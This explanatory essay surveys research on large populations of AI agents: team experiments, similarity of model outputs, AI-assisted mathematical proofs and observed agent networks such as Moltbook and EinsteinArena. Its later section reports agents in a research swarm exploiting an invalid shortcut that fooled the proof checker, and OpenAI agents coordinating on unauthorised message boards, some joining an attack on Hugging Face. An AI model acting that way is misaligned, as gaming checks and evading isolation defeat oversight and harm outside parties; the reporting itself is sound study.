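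One team of 100 agents did 8% to 30% worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. On two of these tasks, it also did worse than the best of 100 separate agents. A single large team counts as only one attempt in the formula, and agents in a team quickly copy each other. In one case, an agent found a new best solution, and ten minutes later six of its eight teammates had submitted the same one. Part of the shortfall might be due to the forum's index, which listed only the newest and unread posts for the largest teams. Wang and colleagues ran each large team size only one to five times per task.

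Teams had a smaller advantage with a stronger model. On eight tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams clearly led on two, and their lead on a third shrank from 11% to 2% as the budget grew. Teams and separate agents tied on three tasks, and separate agents led slightly on the formal proofs, where Qwen's teams had gained most. When a model already does a task well alone, a team has little to improve, much as Kim and colleagues found.

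### Why the results differ

The four experiments that measured answers asked different questions of their groups:

| Experiment | Largest group | Compared with | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 4 | One agent with the same limit on rounds | One final answer |
| Li and colleagues | 8 | One agent | One final answer |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | 30 | Agents who see no peers' answers | The most common answer, and how varied the answers are |
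| Wang and colleagues | 100 | Equally many separate agents | The best submission that a program has scored |

Kim and colleagues divided a fixed number of rounds among the agents, so each had fewer to work with, while Wang and colleagues gave every agent a full 12 hours. A message took a little time from a long session in Wang's experiment, but in Minecraft it took effort from a three-move task.

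How the group chooses its answer matters at least as much. When a program can score every attempt, one good idea is enough and bad ones do no harm. But when agents settle on a single answer through discussion, those with bad ideas can persuade the others to drop a good one. This is another reason to expect cooperation to help most in software and mathematics.

Experiments with managers have also had mixed results. Managers gave the best results in finance, but when Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work, teams did worse on three tasks than agents with no contact. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. Finance tasks divide into parts that a manager can assign at the start, whereas in a long search for faster code, nobody knows in advance which part will matter.

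### Sharing and the loss of variety

Recombination needs different ideas, and sharing makes a group's ideas more alike. On the arithmetic problems that Bertalanič and Fortuna used, agreement between agents rose from 0.51 before debate to 0.78 afterwards. If a hive mind gave all its copies the same knowledge and the same current best solution, two copies could produce little together that either would not have thought of alone.

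Using separate teams is one way around this, and it helped in Wang and colleagues' experiment much as partial contact had helped Derex and Boyd's students. The agents also tagged their forum posts with labels such as WIN and FAIL, which would make it easy to share only the failures between teams.

Keeping agents separate preserves only the variety they already have, and copies of one model may start out very similar. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured agreement of 0.97 before the agents communicated. Each question has only four options and one right answer, so open-ended work is a better test of variety.

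### How alike models are

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a web page. They then used a program to convert each answer into a vector (a list of numbers) and score the similarity between pairs of vectors. Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and those of unrelated texts score about 0.

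Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of requests. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, and two models sometimes produced the same sentence word for word. Answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues called this convergence an artificial hivemind. The models never communicated, so pooling did not cause it.

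The researchers who had earlier attributed many emergent abilities to harsh marking, joined by two colleagues, criticised this work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026). They first re-examined its best-known example, Jiang and colleagues' report that metaphors about time fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor and 13.6% a weaver (some answers gave several metaphors). In data from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% anything to do with weaving. They concluded that there was one dominant idea and a long tail of rare ones.

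Their second objection is to the comparison with unrelated requests, because two answers about time will share words and style even if one compares it to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with clearly different ideas still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Among the pairs that Jiang and colleagues had collected with settings meant to increase variety, 61% scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but pairs above 0.8 were still two to three times as common as among answers with clearly different ideas.

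The critics also pointed out that nobody had measured how much people's answers vary. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models might only be reproducing a human habit. The critics tried to collect answers from people themselves, but the attempt failed because they suspected that most submissions came from language models.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied a human comparison. They took 390 requests in 13 languages that several volunteers had already answered for a public collection, and gave the same requests to 23 openly available models:

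| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because one person who answered the same question 50 times might also repeat a lot. Different models gave more similar answers than different people did in 12 of the 13 languages, all but Basque. The gap between one model and different people appeared in all 13 languages, even when the researchers compared short strings of letters instead of a program's lists of numbers. Models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but cutting them to the same length hardly changed that gap. The human sample was small, with around three answers per request.

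The claim that models have only two ideas about time does not hold up after the critique and the new data, and the original similarity scores exaggerate the convergence. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* refers more cautiously to two visible regions in a simplified picture. The finding that models repeat themselves and one another more than people do still holds. However, text similarity isn't the correlation r in the formula for the effective number, since reports can share most of their wording yet reach opposite conclusions, or contain the same mistake despite being very different.

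For a country of experts, unusual ideas matter as much as the dominant one. Of the critics' 750 answers, 6% used metaphors that appeared fewer than seven times each. At the same rate, fifty million answers would include three million unusual ones. A search that rewarded rare ideas could find them, while a vote or an average would favor the common river metaphors. However, the unusual answers came mostly from five of the 15 models, so copies of a single model might produce a smaller share of them.

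Operators can easily make answers somewhat more varied by changing the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as poets known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Such prompts seem to spread answers more evenly over ideas that a model already produces, but a discovery may require an idea that the model does not already produce.

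Using different models seems to help more, judging by both the similarity scores and the mixed teams of Bertalanič and Fortuna. A country with several kinds of model, including some slightly weaker ones, might therefore discover more than 50 million copies of the best model. Better models may also be more alike, since Davey and colleagues found a larger gap between models and people in languages that a model handled well. That is only an association, and it might not apply to scientific ability.

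### Is there a threshold in group size?

None of these experiments found a group size beyond which results suddenly and reliably improved sharply. In Kim and colleagues' formula, the number of agents had no clear effect by itself, and performance rose linearly with the model's ability. Li and colleagues found that performance peaked and then fell as groups grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted smooth curves to results from groups of up to 30 agents, and curves fitted only to groups of five or fewer predicted the results of larger groups with an average error of at most 12%.

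The nearest thing to a threshold appeared on the network task. With 100 agents, the best of twenty teams of five scored 77.6, below the 81.5 of separate agents. Ten teams of ten reached 95.1, and two teams of 50 both reached the maximum of 100. Sharing seems to have started to help somewhere between five and ten members per team. But a real threshold should appear more consistently across tasks. On a chip-programming task, the same three team sizes scored 13.9, 16.5 and 14.5, and on a geophysics task, team size made little difference up to 50.

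Li and colleagues describe a much larger experiment by Qian and colleagues, in which hundreds or thousands of agents were connected in a network that limited what each one read. As the number of agents grew, performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then faster, and then levelling off. A researcher who tried only a few group sizes could mistake the steep middle of the curve for a jump. Nothing in the levelling-off suggests that performance would rise again in still larger groups.

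Surprises came instead from differences between groups of the same size. One of the ten DeepSeek teams working on the chip program scored 31.8, far above every other run, with the same model, task and number of members as the other nine. If a few teams in a million do that well, a country of experts could produce remarkable results without crossing any threshold, and nobody could predict which team would succeed.

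The largest team in Wang and colleagues' experiment had 100 agents, and a population of 50 million agents would be 500,000 times as large. If team scores followed a normal distribution, the best of ten teams would score 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of five million teams about 5.2. That would be a modest gain from 500,000 times as much computing power. The gain could be far greater if scores followed a Pareto distribution, as it could for Jones's recipes, but ten runs per task are too few to tell which distribution applies.

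## Discoveries AI systems have made across fields

In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why language models seemed not to have made discoveries by connecting facts from their training data. Each model already had expertise in nearly every field, having been trained on much of what people have written, yet Patel knew of no such discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would have made some, such as finding a treatment implied by two separate medical findings.

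Amodei replied that the models knew enough but weren't yet skilled enough to put it together, and that he expected this to change. When Patel interviewed him again in 2026, Amodei's remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as "some fundamental scientific discovery like CRISPR". It is also possible that few people had asked the models to put together what they knew. A model responds to the request it is given, whereas the reader Patel imagined notices things while looking for something else.

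These answers lead to different expectations. If the models lacked skill, better ones should find connections in many fields. If checking was the obstacle, discoveries should come first in mathematics. If nobody had asked, results should follow soon after someone gives a good model a long list of open questions. By the end of November 2026, the puzzle still mostly applied to biology and medicine, but no longer to mathematics, where models had improved greatly and had received such a list.

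### Biology and materials

Kohli (2026), who leads scientific research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that breadth gives AI a unique ability to make new connections, since hardly anyone is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics. But the best-known successes he describes came from systems that specialized in one field. AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements to predict the shapes of proteins, and GNoME learned to predict which crystals are stable.

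The AI system GNoME proposed 2.2 million new materials and rated 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Kohli's team estimated that publishing them delivered 800 years' worth of progress in a day. The estimate measures a jump in predictions, and Kohli acknowledges that laboratories must still make and test the best candidates. A laboratory testing ten a day would need 104 years to test all 380,000.

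One of Kohli's cases does connect two areas of medicine. In 2019, Regina Barzilay's team at MIT used a neural network to search a digital library of molecules and found that one previously studied for diabetes, now called halicin, kills drug-resistant bacteria. The link resembles the one Swanson found between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, but it came from screening molecules rather than reading two literatures.

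Newer systems use language models trained on a wide range of text. Google's AI co-scientist runs what Genewein and colleagues call hypothesis tournaments, in which agents propose, criticise and rank ideas. It has suggested existing drugs for leukaemia, and laboratory tests on cells supported some of the suggestions. In its best-known test, biologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA end up in many species of bacteria. Within two days, it proposed that the DNA uses tails from different viruses, an explanation the group had reached through years of experiments but had not yet published. However, the system had access to an earlier paper by the group that contained an important part of the answer.

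James Zou's group at Stanford built the Virtual Lab, in which AI agents with roles such as immunologist and computer scientist hold meetings under an AI leader. The agents redesigned four known nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to work against newer variants of the COVID virus. People set the goal, then made and tested the molecules. Of 92 designs, two bound better to recent variants in the laboratory, which is only an early step towards a treatment.

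Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in 2025, reads papers and analyses data for up to 12 hours. Its developers reported seven discoveries, three of which reproduced human findings that Kosmos had not seen. Outside scientists judged about 79% of the statements in its reports accurate, but fewer than 60% of those that combined separate findings, a task Patel expected a well-read model to do well.

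### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow that breaks down in this way, in which a fluid starts at rest and, under a smooth force, forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up.

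Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judged that the proof, if it held up, was by a significant margin the most important an AI model had found. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) pointed out that the case without an outside force remained open.

The work went through these stages:

1. OpenAI assigned groups of agents to the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Separate groups received the versions of Navier–Stokes that would prove smoothness and those that would disprove it.
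2. Nearly 100 agents working together for about 50 hours solved one of the easier problems, a similar question about fluids without viscosity.
3. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was promising. They moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result.
4. The groups tried different approaches. After a while, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them on to others.
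5. About 88 hours after the start, one group of around 10,000 agents found the solution. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents did all of this, each sent about three messages an hour and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent, so the agents did most of their work separately. The design resembles the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment, which explored different paths before sharing results.

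This is the best public example of agents pooling insights to make a major discovery, but it does not show that pooling was necessary. OpenAI reported no comparison with 10,000 agents that never communicated, and it replaced the model with a better-trained version during the effort. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which helps explain why nobody has repeated the work with different setups.

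People also supplied a valuable hint, since OpenAI began its work after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that mathematicians were soon exchanging rumours about where OpenAI's proof had come from, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The company says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's unpublished work. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If that happened, the model would have pooled the ideas of scientists who had never agreed to share them.

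### What the computer checked

OpenAI published a written paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two don't match, although readers had assumed that the Lean proof confirmed the paper. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and reaches its conclusion by a different calculation. Another estimate differs in both content and proof.

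They illustrate the problem with school algebra. Suppose someone trying to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1 wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1 instead of 1. When asked to translate the faulty proof into Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof was valid, but the original argument was still wrong.

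Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written argument is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the paper and the code matters for AI systems that read one another's work. A million copies could safely use the theorem, but copies that borrowed an intermediate step from the paper, which no computer had checked, might spread a mistake.

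### Hundreds of results from single prompts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to something it published. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) tallied the claims four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

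The method differed greatly from the one used in the Navier–Stokes effort. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to a *Scientific American* report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes effort used at least 6,500 times as many.

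Mathematicians have checked the most prominent claims to very different degrees. These include three that OpenAI announced later in October:

| Claim | State of checking |
|---|---|
| Quasi-Riemann: no zeros of the zeta function beyond a fixed boundary | Experts have worked through a proof |
| A special case of the Hodge conjecture | Unchecked in late November |
| The Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study |
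| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | Five physicists are reviewing an unpublished proof of 1,147 pages |

The quasi-Riemann result had the best reception. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that a person who proved this would win "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. One manuscript puts the boundary at 7/8 and another at 11/12, the weaker claim. kwnorton recounts in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech believed the 11/12 proof was correct, and that techniques he and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed contributed to it. People also edited that manuscript to make it readable. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) noted that human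 experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

The Hodge result came without such help. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim was glad to have the result, which removed technical difficulties from his own work. But he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. If it contains an error, work that relies on it may have to be redone.

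### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest result came from Anthropic. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It states that the zeros of the zeta function, the points where the function equals zero, all lie on one line, apart from a simple and well-understood set. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

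Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao telling Patel in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. By Alpöge's account, the proof came from a connection. He writes that he had set out to combine "two quite different ideas" that both appeared in a simplified problem. He then found the right setting to try the same thing on the real problem.

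The argument adapts a method Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogous statement for number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov's method counts how many times a function vanishes at the same point, which mathematicians can find by differentiating the function. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so Alpöge and Claude replaced this step with a long chain of theta lifts, operations from another part of number theory that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed that the chain should have √X links for a sum of X terms, so a sum of a million terms needs a thousand links. Alpöge thought this one-line proposal would astonish fellow mathematicians.

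People contributed a lot to the proof. Alpöge chose the direction and had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, although he writes that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, quoted by 72news.ru, called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people had built. That reliance fits recombining existing ideas better than inventing new concepts. But the case does not settle whether AI faces an abstraction barrier, because hardly anyone understands the whole argument yet. According to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and rough to tell whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

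The evidence that the Riemann Hypothesis is true is very strong. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code successfully, two programs had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers had accepted every step. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that programmers have written versions of the checker in different languages, and that separate versions are unlikely to share a bug. Correlated errors would be a serious worry if a copy of Claude were checking Claude's work instead.

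*An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also repeated the checks and found no errors, and that Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has started to simplify the proof, cutting the code to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. The proof also shows that the quasi-Riemann claims are true, since if all the relevant zeros lie on one line, none can lie beyond 7/8, though the arguments in OpenAI's manuscripts could still contain mistakes.

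### Why mathematics moved first

The Lean community took about a day to check a proof too long for any person to read. The first trial results on Swanson's fish-oil idea took about two years. A "country of experts" could therefore build on a new theorem the same week, but it would have to wait for laboratory tests of a new drug candidate.

Mathematicians also write down their open questions precisely, so OpenAI could give its model 4,000 questions that someone had already thought worth asking. Biologists have few such lists. The fish-oil discovery began when Swanson noticed a question that nobody had posed, and no AI result described here clearly began that way. Part of Patel's puzzle therefore remains. Models can now find missed connections when a person poses the question, but there is much less evidence that they find valuable connections unprompted.

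Understanding a result still takes people about as long as before, and for mathematicians understanding is much of the point. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told *Scientific American* that a proof of the hypothesis that was both correct and understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Mathematicians have the correct proof, but they can't use the dictionary until somebody works out what it contains.

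### Was this a jump, and did anyone foresee it?

In the 26 years after the Clay Institute announced its seven problems, mathematicians solved one. Then AI systems, under human direction, produced computer-checked solutions to two more within 11 weeks. At the earlier rate, two solutions would have taken about 52 years. The sample is tiny, and the institute waits at least two years after publication before it considers a prize, but this is clearly a jump in results within mathematics. It has had little effect outside the field so far. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, and many mathematicians already assumed it was true.

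OpenAI's publishing schedule made the change look somewhat more sudden than it was. In September, the company said its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in under a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. It then published hundreds of results on one day in October. OpenAI also describes a "step change" in the performance of the model it had been training since late August. Its staff could see this before anyone else, so the company could better anticipate what followed than outside forecasters could.

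Those forecasters mostly got the timing wrong. Zvi collected their predictions in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Five weeks before the announcement, Tao suggested that a proof might come in 2050. A week before it, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still 2035, and as recently as July it had been the 2040s. Many of the site's users rarely update their forecasts, so Zvi thinks they really expected a proof somewhat earlier, though not close to 2026. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. This is only one event, but the longer-range forecasts were too late by about nine years or more.

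A few people did better. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet that a proof would come by the end of 2026, and won $200. In a July post, a writer called Myk gave the date 21 November 2026, which was the day of the Lean certification. But Myk also imagined in the post that "Goedel falls" in February 2027, apparently meaning Kurt Gödel's long-proven theorems on the limits of proof, so the match looks like luck.

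The timing of the advance was much more surprising than the type of advance. For years, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a milestone for advanced AI, and Tao had correctly described what a proof might involve. Nobody seems to have predicted the particular connection, which is unsurprising if identifying it is most of the work of the proof.

The surprise of the proof then pushed some forecasts far in the other direction. On prediction markets, the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in a week. Zvi called this an overreaction.

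### Pooling, breadth or search

The October results are the strongest evidence that one model's breadth and skill can produce discoveries without agents pooling what they learn. A single agent with a single prompt has no other agents to learn from. Its weights came from training in which many machines averaged their gradients, but so did the weights of earlier models that found far less. Search also played a part, since OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and published nothing from most attempts.

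AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, relies even more on search. A language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program while another program scores each version and keeps the best. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and anyone can confirm the answer by working through the algebra. The system only needed to make many attempts and recognise an improvement, without connecting distant fields.

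The Riemann proof involved a slower and more familiar way of sharing knowledge. Zvi notes that the timeline in Alpöge's letter starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis. A discovery by one company's model apparently gave a mathematician and a rival company's model a starting point, and they finished within six weeks. The models shared no weights or memory, and the idea passed between them through a public release.

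## Large populations of AI agents observed in use

In 2026, Google DeepMind set 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on 71 mathematics problems ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures. The agents could post on a message board and write to one another privately. A program checked their proofs, and every accepted proof went into a library that all of them could read. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes the run. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's summary in *Import AI 472*, the agents correctly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found an invalid shortcut that the checking program accepted. Within 27 minutes, the program had marked the other 34 problems as solved.

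### A jump in the score alone

The score rose from 52% to 100% in 27 minutes, less than half the time the first 37 solutions had taken. At the earlier pace, the agents would have solved about 18 more problems in that time, and probably fewer, since the hardest ones were presumably still left. Pooling produced a sudden jump in the score but not in the agents' ability, since their weights did not change during the run and they learned no mathematics from the shortcut.

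The agents had all received the same instruction not to cheat, but they behaved in four different ways:

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 9% | Used the shortcut |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it |
| Objectors | 24% | Refused, and reported it or warned others |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed it |

Only 14 agents used the shortcut, so each "solved" between two and three problems on average. In a hive mind, every copy would soon have known about it, but most of these agents never found out. The score still reached its maximum because a problem left the shared list as soon as any agent had an accepted answer. A few well-informed agents can therefore change a collective's results before the rest learn what they know.

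Some agents converted after noticing invalid proofs entering the library and concluding that the rule against cheating was a bluff. Others converted after losing problems they had been working on honestly to agents that spent a fraction of the effort. The objectors outnumbered the users and converts by 24 to 14, but nobody monitored their reports during the run, and they could not dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

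In Wang's experiments with teams, bad ideas did little harm because a program scored every attempt. That protection works only if the scoring is sound. The library would have spread a valid new method just as readily as an invalid one, and a person could not have told them apart from the score alone, but could have by reading a few of the late proofs.

### Message boards that nobody had authorised

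DeepMind gave its agents a place to share, but in two other cases in 2026, OpenAI's agents made their own. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports the main figures on the July case from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, an average of nearly 60 per agent. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, call the episode a security incident, but also "days of sustained, coordinated work by agents acting on their own".

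An earlier case, from June, came to light afterwards. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a public website while working on a task that involved looking things up. Clark reports that the agents asked one another for answers and pooled their results, and that OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

Developers usually test one agent at a time and assume that many agents will behave like separate copies of it. These cases show that the assumption can fail even when nobody decided to build a collective. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. Forecasts of ability have the same weakness, since a forecaster who correctly predicted what one isolated agent could do would still have missed what 1,200 agents did once they were in contact.

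A single observed case can prove that something is possible, but not how often it happens, because uneventful runs usually go uninvestigated. It also can't show how much the pooling contributed. OpenAI would need a second group of 1,200 agents with the same tasks and no message board to measure that. DeepMind's run has the same limitation, since the agents might never have found the shortcut in another run.

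Chance discoveries become more likely as a population grows, just as enough independent attempts can solve a task that one attempt almost always fails. If agents share a library, only one of them has to make a discovery for the rest to use it. A very large population could make it easier to predict that agents will find a rare flaw or a rare good idea, but not what it will be.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents write posts, comment and vote. It opened in January 2026 and soon had more than a million registered agents. If having many agents that can communicate were enough to create collective intelligence, it should have appeared there.

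To test this, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, placed their own agents on the network, disguised as ordinary members, to post three kinds of problem. The first came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The second was school arithmetic, with the question in a post and the necessary facts in comments from several accounts. The third only required each agent to read the last number in a thread and write the next one in a simple sequence.

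| Problem | Posts | Posts that no other agent answered | Results where agents did answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct comment on 4 of 35 questions |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90% | 11 of 12 attempts correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments correct |

At least one comment was correct on 0.19% of all the exam questions. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%, and both models are common among Moltbook's agents. Nearly all of this gap arises because most questions drew no comments. On the 35 that did, GPT-5.2 got five right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven, and the network got four. The researchers had also told the models to answer, whereas agents on Moltbook were free to ignore the questions.

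Discussion added nothing to the best individual comment. A model that judged each thread as a whole found that only three reached the right answer. The researchers also removed comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models as hints. Three models then did better, five did worse and one did the same, and no score changed by more than four questions. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

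The arithmetic problems come closest to testing pooling, because no single comment held enough information to solve them. Agents that tried almost always combined the facts correctly, so the agents could pool information but rarely did. If every post had drawn similar attempts, the network would have solved about ten times as many problems without any agent becoming more capable.

### How Moltbook's agents were connected

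*Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examines the network's records from January to March. Of 1.6 million registered agents, only 174,458 had posted or commented, and 93.5% of posts had no replies. The researchers also looked for signs that accounts belonged to coordinated groups, such as near-identical posts. Two thirds of the active agents showed at least one sign. Excluding them leaves about 59,000 agents, less than 4% of those registered. A stricter test that required two signs would exclude only 37% of active agents, but by either test the registration figure greatly overstates the size of the collective.

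Most groups on Moltbook consisted of one prominent agent and many commenters who interacted little with one another. Lu and colleagues measured how equally the members of a group took part in the wider network, on a scale from near 0 when one member dominates to 1 when all are equal. Moltbook scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for face-to-face contacts at a scientific conference.

They then simulated how a convention spreads among 100 agents and found a real threshold. The agents met in random groups of three, and an agent always adopted the convention once the other two had. When 5% of agents were adopters at the start, fewer than 2% were at the end. When 15% were adopters at the start, 97% were at the end. With a starting share of 10%, every run ended near either 1% or 96%. As in Granovetter's model of adoption, a small difference at the start decides the outcome, so a forecaster who knew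 only the approximate starting share could not predict whether the convention would spread.

The simulation gives weaker support to the paper's explanation that Moltbook failed because it lacks real group discussion. When agents met in pairs, a starting share of 5% was enough for the convention to reach about 91% of them, so meeting in groups hindered its spread. The adoption rules also differed between pairs and groups, which makes it hard to tell how much the structure mattered.

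In a further test with 22 language models, the score for equal participation hardly varied between models, but the researchers had assigned the groups themselves. Adoption of the convention evidently depends on the model as well as the connections, since it ranged from almost no agents to almost all across the models. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the spread of a convention rather than joint problem-solving, and that they can't separate the agents' habits from the effects of Moltbook's design because they studied only one platform.

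### A network with problems to solve

EinsteinArena, which opened in March 2026, also lets agents from anywhere join and talk, but it gives them open mathematics problems to work on (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*). Each problem has a public program that scores any proposed solution. Agents can see the best solutions so far and discuss them in a forum for each problem. By May they had set new records on 11 of the 15 problems listed. Some gains were tiny. In a problem about packing circles into a rectangle, the record changed only from the seventh decimal place onwards.

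The largest advance concerned the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in 11, where mathematicians look for arrangements with as many spheres as possible. The record stood at 582 for about 40 years, then rose to 592, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593.

On EinsteinArena, one agent posted an arrangement of 594 spheres that was nearly valid. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, started from this public solution and replaced the score with a similar quantity that was easier to minimise, which cut the error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. KawaiiCorgi then noticed that the numbers describing the spheres' relative positions were almost whole, and rounded them to get an exact arrangement that the program could certify. Bianchi and colleagues later directed agents to extend the result, and the agents reached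 600 spheres fairly easily. An agent compared the arrangements from 594 to 600 and found a common core of 496 spheres, which led to a different construction with 604.

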